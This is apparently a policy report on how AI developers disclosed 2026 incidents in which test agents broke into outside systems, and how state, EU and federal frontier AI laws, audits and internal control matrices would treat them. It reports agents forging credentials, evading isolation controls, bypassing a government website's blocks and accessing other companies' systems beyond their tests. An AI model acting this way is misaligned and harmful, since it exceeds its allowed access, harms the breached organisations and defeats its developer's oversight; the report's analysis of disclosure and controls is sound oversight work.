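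In the Medicare case, the time OpenAI took to detect the access explains only the first part of the delay. The company found it while reviewing billions of agent runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". That may be true, but the public record doesn't show what the company did during those 29 days. OpenAI had told Hugging Face within hours, though that was a live emergency in which both companies were tracing the same stolen credentials.

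OpenAI sent its notice to a mailbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Security researchers routinely report vulnerabilities through such mailboxes, so this does not necessarily show that the company considered the matter minor. The email described what the model had done and offered a briefing with supporting evidence, which suggests that OpenAI was not trying to keep the government from finding out. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason for waiting.

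The record is too thin to show whether Meta was about to publish its incident or would never have done so. Mann broke the story for The Information in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta confirmed it on 5 August and said it was still investigating. Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If that included Meta, the company had known for perhaps a week or two.

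Google is the only one of the four companies known to have decided against public disclosure. It judged the incidents too minor to disclose because the model had caused no damage and, by Google's account, had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google made sure that the three affected companies knew, and a spokesperson said it had also notified the authorities (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*).

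Google's reason is less convincing because Anthropic faced much the same choice and decided differently. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the model also identified its target as real and stopped, and Anthropic published the incident six days after finding it. Readers of Google's statement have to accept the company's own judgment that nothing important happened, and for about seven weeks nobody outside a small circle could question that judgment.

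A prompt disclosure can also leave out a great deal. OpenAI issued its first statement a day after it made the connection, but a week later *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still contrasted it with the victim's much fuller account. OpenAI did not disclose the warnings it had missed in May, June and early July until the technical report in late August. Some of that delay was reasonable, since OpenAI was still reconstructing events with outside advisers. But judging the company only by the date of its first statement would overlook its most useful admission, that it had missed those warnings.

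### One disclosure led to the next

Most of these cases became known because Hugging Face detected an intruder and disclosed the attack on 16 July. It did not yet know who was responsible, and it reported the attack to law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from activity on its own systems, so it might have found its connection to the attack without Hugging Face's disclosure. But OpenAI's public statement on 21 July led Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later. The Hugging Face incident also prompted Irregular's warning to Google and the OpenAI review that uncovered the Medicare access.

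Anthropic's logs had contained evidence of an incident since April, but nobody looked for it until another company's incident became public. This is good evidence that publishing incidents helps to find others. A confidential report to a regulator would have had the same effect only if the regulator had passed the warning on.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

The Meta story depended on people willing to talk to a reporter, which contracts can discourage. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred signatories from mentioning that it existed.

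Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to the promise and removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have information about the risks of their systems that outsiders lack, and little obligation to share it. Confidentiality agreements kept employees from sharing it themselves, they wrote. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because those laws mostly cover people who report illegal acts, and many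 of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

The letter asked companies to drop any ban on criticism about risks, allow open criticism, and set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. It also asked them not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee. That July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. State frontier AI laws have since added protections for employees who report serious risks.

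The exit agreements gave OpenAI a way to keep former staff quiet, and their secrecy clause made this hard to discover. The agreements don't show that the company hid a particular danger, and the letter did not identify one, but they weaken any argument that former employees' silence means there was nothing to report.

### What the laws count as an incident

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law on 6 July 2026 (WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)), five days before the Hugging Face intrusion began. It takes effect in January 2027, too late for any of the five cases, but its definition can still be tested on them. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

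1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

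A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur before anyone suffers harm.

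| Instrument | Deadline for the first report | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same four kinds of incident as in Illinois |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Closely aligned with California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The four kinds listed above |
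| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Serious incidents, with cybersecurity breaches listed separately from death and injury |

The three state laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines, with California allowing five times as long as New York or Illinois. The EU code sets its deadline by the type of incident, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The code fits the 2026 cases better because it has a separate category for cybersecurity breaches. However, OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and The Next Web notes that European reporting rules may not cover it. Illinois defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so its definition covers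 unreleased models too.

### The 2026 cases under the Illinois definition

None of the five cases fits the first three kinds of incident. No known death or injury followed from any of them, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. A lawyer might argue that the loose wording of the second kind covers smaller harms, but on a natural reading a catastrophic risk materialises only when something catastrophic happens. The remaining possibility is deception against the developer.

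The Hugging Face incident is the only one with a serious argument for being reportable on that ground. OpenAI's agents forged credentials on its internal systems and got around the controls meant to isolate them. Whether that counts as "deceptive techniques" is debatable, since fooling a computer system is different from misleading a person. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not whether agents would subvert its own controls. OpenAI itself described the incident as a "critical shift" in the security landscape, which is some evidence of increased catastrophic risk. A cautious developer would report the incident, but one that didn't could reasonably defend its decision.

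Even then, the duty might have changed nothing. If the 72 hours had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report, and it published on 21 July. But perhaps the 72 hours should have started on 5 July, when staff discovered the takeover of the internal server. A report would then have been due by 8 July, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. However, OpenAI could have argued on 5 July that it did not yet have evidence of increased catastrophic risk, and a report to a state agency would not by itself have stopped the tests.

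The other four cases would almost certainly not have been reportable:

- **Medicare:** the agent got round blocks on a government website. It did not deceive OpenAI, so the longest known delay in telling a victim falls outside the definition.
- **Anthropic:** a misconfigured test left an open path to the internet. The models used tricks against outsiders, but Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test.
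- **Meta:** the model also reached the internet through a misconfiguration, and the public accounts do not mention deception of Meta.
- **Google:** the model guessed or found login details for outside systems that it apparently thought were part of the test.

California's law was already in force when these incidents happened, and because it uses the same definition, it would lead to the same conclusions about them. It also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell from public records whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the state.

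For the Medicare case, the definition matters far more than the deadline. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under a 72-hour rule and by 27 August under California's 15-day rule. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, so it would have missed both deadlines, but neither applied. A report in Illinois would not have warned Australia either, because the law requires developers to report to a state agency and the attorney general, but not to the organisation their model broke into.

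The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a broader definition. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and critical failures of a developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require deception. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have met that test, and the Anthropic cases might have. In August 2026, after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company calling for federal disclosure obligations for frontier model evaluations.

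The objection to broad definitions is that agents often try forbidden things, so reports of blocked attempts could overwhelm an agency with few technical staff. A narrower rule might avoid this by requiring a developer to report only when its model gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not it caused damage. This would cover all five cases but exclude failed attempts. Google would have to report its incidents to an official, though it could still argue that they were harmless.

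In Illinois, the reporting clock starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer that never searches its logs never starts it. Searching thoroughly also creates work and legal exposure for the developer. From 2028, Illinois partly addresses this by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, which an auditor can then test.

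Another weakness is how little the reports must contain. In Illinois, the initial report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement", and later amendments are optional. OpenAI could have met that standard without mentioning the warnings it missed. Ziosi and co-authors similarly argue that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list does not include other developers. A confidential filing would therefore not have prompted Anthropic to check its logs in July 2026. The first public summary, anonymised and aggregated, is due by January 2029.

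### Counting only the concealment that failed

Outsiders can count a concealed incident only after someone exposes it. Suppose developers have 20 incidents in a year, disclose 10 and hide 10, and reporters uncover 2 of the hidden ones. The public record then contains 12 incidents, and the apparent concealment rate is about 17%, while the true rate is 50%. If reporters uncover 6 instead, the apparent rate rises to 37.5%, even though the companies' behavior hasn't changed.

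This makes the 2026 record a poor guide to how common concealment is. Google's decision is one known case of deliberate public silence among five, but that does not establish a rate of 20%. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misbehaving agents in September, and Anthropic reported a fourth break-in that month, so both now have longer lists of disclosed incidents than a developer that has never checked. A new reporting law could also make concealment seem to rise by exposing more of it.

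A search of complete records avoids part of this problem because it does not rely on leaks. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. Knowing the total makes it possible to calculate this rate, though it covers only the runs Anthropic chose to examine and the break-ins its search could recognise. At that rate, an outside auditor who picked 1,000 runs at random from a very large log would have about a 4% chance of seeing even one break-in. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need roughly 70,000 runs, far too many for people to read without automated search.

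## Deciding which developers a law covers and what it requires

The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident would have excluded at least four of the five known cases from 2026. A law's definition of a developer can similarly exclude a whole company. Drafters of an audit requirement have to decide who must comply, what standard applies and when someone checks compliance. Existing laws and bills differ on all three.

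Illinois is the only US state that requires audits. The state Senate passed the bill, SB 315, on 21 May 2026, and the House approved it 110 to 0 six days later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendments after the Senate vote, so the enacted wording should match the version that the Illinois General Assembly printed after that vote.

### Whom the thresholds cover

In Illinois, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but only the large ones must write a framework and hire an auditor.

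California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same two thresholds. Utah's HB 286 also used them, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Few companies exceed both thresholds. A draft federal bill from June 2026 also used the $500 million figure, and *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the bill would cover.

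That draft led to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, which keeps the computing test but counts spending as well as revenue. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The two texts would apply quite differently to the invented companies below.

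| Invented company | Illinois | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Market leader: 5 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion a year in revenue, $30 billion spent on AI in three years | Large: framework and audit | Very large: framework, audit and continuing assessment |
| Retail group: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $50 billion a year from its shops, $600 million spent on AI | Large: framework and audit | Release and incident reports only |
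| Young lab: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $100 million in revenue over three years, $3 billion spent on AI | Release and incident reports only | Large: framework and audit |
| Private lab: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, no revenue, $3 billion spent on AI, model used only by its own staff | Little beyond incident reports | Little beyond incident reports |
| Efficient lab: 3 × 10²⁴ operations, $2 billion a year in revenue | Not covered | Not covered |

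Illinois counts all of a company's revenue, so the retail group's grocery sales make it subject to the full audit duty, while the young lab is exempt despite having an equally powerful model. The state's test also responds slowly to growth. A lab whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2028 becomes large only in January 2029, and then has another 90 days before it must retain an auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the figures are recalculated on the first day of every month.

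The most serious gap is a lab that has no revenue and keeps its models inside the company. Keeping a model internal doesn't by itself exempt a developer, because both texts define a frontier developer by what it trains. In Illinois, a large developer's framework must cover internal use, and the company must send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But a lab without revenue doesn't count as a large developer, and a lab that releases nothing never has to publish a release report. The FRONTIER Act doesn't close the gap, because a developer must meet both its revenue test and its spending test, and money from investors isn't revenue. A drafter could close it by letting either test suffice.

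The efficient lab is also a realistic case. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters in use (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. By that rule, a model with 500 billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek reported at the time that V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models.

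A developer can also save computing through distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. Illinois's definition counts the computing used to train the small model and for any later fine-tuning, but does not clearly include the computing used for the large model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 expressly covered distilled models whose computing cost more than $5 million.

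A fixed number also ages. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2027 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2030, well under the line. The FRONTIER Act lets an official in the Commerce Department adjust its thresholds in light of such improvements, but only upwards. (The introduced text also prints the threshold as 10 times 26, or 260 operations, which would cover practically any general-purpose model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended 10²⁶.)

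A law could instead define coverage by capability, for example by whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. This tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Developers therefore have an incentive to test carelessly and avoid coverage. Williams and Freund identified the same incentive in Anthropic's old policy.

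The EU AI Act combines the two approaches. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue test. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

California nearly enacted an audit law two years before Illinois. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because a test based on size and cost ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. The EU's designation power answers it fairly well. A computing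 threshold is an easy first filter because developers can work out how much computing they will use before training starts. Letting an official add models to the list would then cover a lab that builds a dangerous model with less computing, without making every small company test whether its models could help someone make weapons.

### Three kinds of standard

A law can require a developer to write and follow its own framework, to meet a standard set by someone else, or to keep risk below a stated level. Illinois relies mainly on the developer's own framework, which must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous abilities, its protections against theft of model weights, and the risk that a model used internally gets round oversight. The developer chooses the thresholds and the protections. It breaks the law if it ignores its framework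 or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, but setting a lax threshold is apparently lawful if the developer states it honestly.

The FRONTIER Act would add an outside standard for frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. They could, for instance, make every developer run its biological tests on the exact version it plans to release.

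For very large developers, the bill also sets a standard for the risk itself. A licensed independent verification organization would assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk after accounting for both probability and size. SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act used a vaguer test, forbidding the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that takes effect in January 2027 follows California's framework approach instead.

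A company can follow its framework fully and still fail a test of whether its model is too risky to release. Suppose a framework permits release if a model raises a novice's success rate in a simulated bioweapons task by less than 50 percentage points. Testers measure a rise of 40 points, a reviewer approves the release, and the company releases the tested version. An auditor checking the release against the framework would find full compliance.

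An assessor applying the FRONTIER Act's definition would have to estimate the effects of releasing a model. Suppose the assessor concludes that the release adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people, or 500 expected deaths, and that the model's benefits, mostly faster medical research, are worth 200 lives. The company fails because the risk outweighs the benefits. A filter that cut the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000 would reduce expected deaths to 50, and the company would pass if the filter preserved more than a quarter of the benefits.

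That verdict depends almost entirely on the 1 in 1,000 estimate, and probably nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten. If the true chance was 1 in 10,000, the model was acceptable without the filter. Weighing benefits against risks also permits a very dangerous model if its benefits are large enough. If the benefits were worth 5,000 lives, the unfiltered model would pass easily, but a fixed ceiling of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would still rule it out.

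The EU's code of practice takes a middle position. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. Whether a signatory could release the model in the example therefore depends on how strict its criteria are.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would not forbid a developer that fails its test from releasing the model. The verification organization would report the shortfall and recommend corrections, and the developer would have to respond. Only an imminent catastrophic risk would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development or use. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes this emergency power as a unique feature of the bill.

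The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill leaves AI companies to do their own cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a dangerous model. This objection fully applies to developers that are large but not very large. It only partly applies to very large developers, because a licensed outsider would also judge the analysis, although the company would still make the decision.

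Because the risk estimates are so uncertain, a drafter has good reason to attach penalties to the first two standards and to use a stated level of risk mainly for reporting. A court can establish whether a company tested the right version of a model much more easily than whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

### Yearly, before release or after a major change

Illinois requires an audit every year. If an auditor reviews a company's 2028 records in January 2029, a model released on 1 February 2028 without its reviewer's signature will have been on sale for eleven months before the auditor notices that the signature is missing. The FRONTIER Act keeps the annual audit for large developers but requires an assessment of very large ones at least every six months. At roughly one major release every 110 days, each assessment would cover one or two new models.

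Checks tied to release come sooner, but the existing ones are weak. Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act require a developer to publish its report on a new model before or at release. A company can therefore comply by publishing on launch day, which gives outsiders no time to object before the release. The American AI Security Act would instead provide for a National Security Agency review before release, and the agency's recommendations could delay the launch.

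Even a demanding review before release would miss harm that a model causes earlier. The unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no launch date that would have triggered a review. Illinois's quarterly summaries of internal use are better suited to such a case, though the developer writes them and may propose a different schedule. A law could also require an outside check before a company gives an internal model wide access to the company's systems.

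The remaining option is to require a check after a major change. Illinois requires a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but each large developer decides in its own framework what counts as substantial. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department sets the criteria for both kinds of change. The act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, but it is unclear whether this includes further training that makes a model more capable.

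The same bill has a useful provision for keeping assessments of the largest companies up to date. A verification organization would have seven days to file a supplementary report after concluding that new information, a new ability or a change to a model had undermined its earlier findings. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment, for example after a critical safety incident.

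Models change faster than a company's governance, so a law needs at least one trigger tied to the model in addition to a yearly audit. That trigger should probably apply before the company first puts the model to serious internal use.

### Duties and start dates compared

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must register with the state and the rules on release reports and incidents begin. The duties to have a framework and an auditor start a year later, which probably explains why law firms' summaries disagree about the start dates. The delay for frameworks matters little, because the same companies already publish frameworks under California law.

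| Law or bill | Who has the fullest duties | Main standard | Timing | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Own framework | Report by release; yearly review of the framework | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two tests | Own framework | Similar to California | January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same two tests | Own framework | Yearly audit; report by release or major change | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
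| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated ones | Assess and reduce systemic risk; signatories set their own criteria | Report to regulators by release, then updates | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Above 10²⁶ operations, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | Own framework with federal minimums; benefits must outweigh risk | Yearly audit; assessment at least every six months | A year after enactment; assessments later |

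The FRONTIER Act sets no fixed start date for its assessments because they depend on a verification organization being available to carry them out. Very large developers would have a year from the day the Commerce Department first licenses one with capacity for the work.

### Federal override of state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the clause in the FRONTIER Act that would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI.

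ARI's main complaint is that, in its reading, the override would take effect at once, while the market for verification would take years to develop. If Congress enacted the July text on 1 March 2027, the Californian and New York framework duties would lapse that month, but developers would need no federal framework or audit until March 2028. If the first verification organization got its licence in March 2028, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire one. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supports the bill as the strongest federal proposal so far but asked, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, for state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready.

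The override in the July bill also has no end date. The override in the June draft was limited to three years, which many state politicians already considered too long. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against it, including Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

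The sponsors' positions then diverged. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and perhaps a December floor vote on a combined bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarised on 1 December. The new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company lets its AI systems develop their own successors largely unaided (recursive self-improvement). Trahan published a summary of the changes on 19 November, but *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unreleased.

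A federal floor of this kind would remove most of ARI's timing problem, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. That is easy for incident reports, since a federal deadline of 72 hours is stricter than California's 15 days. Audits are harder to compare because the answer depends on the company. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years must have an audit in Illinois but would not need one under the July text. For a company above the top federal tier, the federal duties would be stricter. Comparing the laws as a whole would give no clear answer, so the new text will need to require a comparison duty by duty, and perhaps company by company.

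Illinois already has a way to spare developers duplicate state and federal compliance work. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. A developer that opts in satisfies Illinois law by complying with the federal substitute, and a failure to comply with it also violates Illinois law. California could keep its own law on similar terms without requiring developers to file twice.

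### Conflict, cost, competition and timing

Industry groups argue that differing state rules are a burden in themselves. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the panel Keith covered that companies face contradictory requirements, citing laws that require age checks while restricting the data needed to perform them. That conflict is real, but it concerns online safety, whereas the three frontier laws mostly differ in degree. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and has a yearly audit can satisfy all three states on those points. The industry's argument would be stronger if a dozen more states passed laws with their own definitions, and Democrats' gains in the states in November make further laws more likely.

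CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it gives almost no information about the cost of auditing a handful of frontier developers.

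Nobody has yet done an audit under the Illinois law, so any price is a guess. A $5 million audit would cost about 1% of revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. Developers would also pay a share of the state's administrative expenses. For a company with close competitors, staff time and any launch delay could easily cost more than the auditor's bill. None of these costs seems large compared with the $1 billion in property damage that the law treats as catastrophic, but drafters should still ask auditors for quotes before setting the audit's scope.

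The figures also explain the worry about incumbents. Fixed costs are a greater burden for a challenger than for the market leader, and an established company may welcome rules that its rivals can barely afford. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, though it has not endorsed the whole bill. OpenAI may sincerely want oversight, or it may expect to cope with it better than others would.

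Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argues in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to large research budgets keeps startups out of the system. Ripon Advance quotes him as wanting smaller innovators to avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". His argument is convincing for ordinary startups, and the bill's graduated tiers also make the increase in requirements less abrupt as a company grows. It is less convincing for a well-funded challenger that has spent $1 billion without earning much. The bill would require such a company to be audited, and the company could reasonably complain, but it can also train a model as dangerous as anyone's.

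The standard a law sets can also favor incumbents. Illinois directs developers to incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the few large companies that form the consensus could settle on practices that suit their own size. Minimum requirements written by people independent of those companies reduce this risk.

The last objection is that nobody knows enough yet to write good standards. Anthropic's experience supports this, since its models became too capable for its quick biology tests. If a law had fixed those tests in 2024, auditors might still be checking that companies run them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended the June draft by replying that private verification organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The office cited no evidence, and an agile organization could adopt methods that suit its clients. The July bill offers some protection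 against this, because an organization must submit its methods when it applies for a licence and can lose the licence if technology makes them obsolete.

Some requirements should remain useful even as the tests change. A law can require developers to test the version they actually release, record the result before deciding, give the decision to someone outside the product team and keep the logs. It can leave the details, such as biology questions and pass marks, to a document that officials revise every year. The first federal version would be due within 180 days of enactment, which is very little time for a new office to write it well.

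## Building internal controls and an internal audit team

A law can require developers to test the version they release and keep the logs, but each developer still has to decide who does the work and who checks it. Other industries have a settled procedure for this. A company lists the failures it wants to prevent, gives each one a control and an owner, and decides which record will prove that staff performed the control. It then tests the controls, rates the severity of any faults and reports them to the board.

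### From a list of failures to a board report

Each entry on the list should be an event that someone could prevent. "Cybersecurity" is too vague, but "a customer uses our model to attack a hospital's network" is specific enough to trace step by step, as Gomez and colleagues recommend. The attack succeeds only if the company's tests miss the model's hacking ability (or managers release the model anyway), its filters let the requests through, its monitoring fails to detect them, and its incident team responds too late. A control at any of these steps could stop it. Nearly every failure involves incident response, so a weakness there usually matters more than a weakness in one filter.

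Gomez and colleagues score five sample risks to illustrate such a list. Three get 15 points: an outsider using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, a state stealing the model's weights, and a model helping someone develop weapons. A test that misses a dangerous ability gets 10, and staff misusing an unreleased model gets 8. None of the five covers a model breaking into other organisations' systems on its own during a test, which happened repeatedly in the following months. The list was only an example, but the gap is a good reason to review a real one after every serious incident, including those at rival developers.

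The owner of a control should be one named person with authority over the staff and budget involved, because if a committee owns it, no one person has to explain a lapse.

The best record of a control is created by a computer system when the control runs, and the person performing the control can't edit it later. A spreadsheet completed the week before an audit proves very little. The record should also include refusals and the reviewer's initial decisions, because final approvals alone don't show whether anyone pressured the reviewer to approve.

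Testing covers both the design and the operation of each control. A control has a design fault if it would fail even when everyone followed it, for example if the release system checks that a reviewer signed but not which version they approved. It has an operating fault if it is well designed but staff skip it.

Auditors can check every release because there are few, but for controls that run more often, they usually check a sample. Suppose staff approved 400 requests to use an unreleased model last year, and 40 of the approvals lacked a proper review. A random sample of 25 approvals has about a 93% chance of including at least one of those 40. If only 8 lacked a proper review, the chance falls to about 41%. For rare but dangerous faults, it is better to have a computer compare every approval with the access logs.

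The grade should depend on what a fault could have caused, even if nothing happened. Under US rules for listed companies, the most severe grade, a material weakness, applies when there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error in the accounts, whether or not anyone finds such an error. Accountants can define "material" in money, but a developer has to write its own definition, such as any fault that could let an untested model reach customers. A second control that would have caught the problem can justify a less severe grade. A fault that returns after management claimed to have fixed it should get a more severe one.

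The report to the board should name who will correct each fault and by when. Gomez and colleagues give an example finding in which a company had deleted the conversations around its incidents before investigators could study them. They grade the finding as medium and recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. Internal audit then checks that management has made the change.

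### A control matrix for four risks

The matrix below applies the procedure to the imaginary company with the release rule. The deadlines and grades are illustrative, and a real company would need many more rows.

| Area and owner | Objective | Control | Evidence | Test | Minor fault | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions (executive in charge of releases) | Customers never get a version that nobody has tested and reviewed | The release system accepts only the version that the reviewer signed for | Test results, signature and release log, all with times | Compare the released file with the tested file for every release | The reviewer signed in time but left a field on the form blank | The released file differs from the tested one, and nobody repeated the tests |
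| Security of model weights (head of security) | Nobody copies the weights without permission | Two people approve each transfer, and access expires after 30 days | Approvals, list of people with access, transfer log | Match every transfer to two approvals, then attempt one with a single approval | An account stayed open for two days after its owner changed teams, but nobody used it | One engineer can copy all the weights without leaving a trace |
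| Internal use of unreleased models (head of research) | A model reaches only the tools and networks approved for it | The risk team approves each new use, and technical blocks stop everything else | Approvals, network settings, records of the model's actions | Try to reach the internet from inside the test environment | A team renewed its approval a week late and changed nothing else | Agents reached outside systems because nobody had switched on the block |
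| Escalation of incidents (head of incident response) | Someone who can stop the work learns of a serious alert within four hours | Staff pass on every alert of a listed kind, and only the incident lead can close it | Times of the alert, the message and the decision | Plant a false alert, and trace real ones from start to finish | The message took five hours, but the work had already stopped | The team running the test closed the alert itself and carried on |

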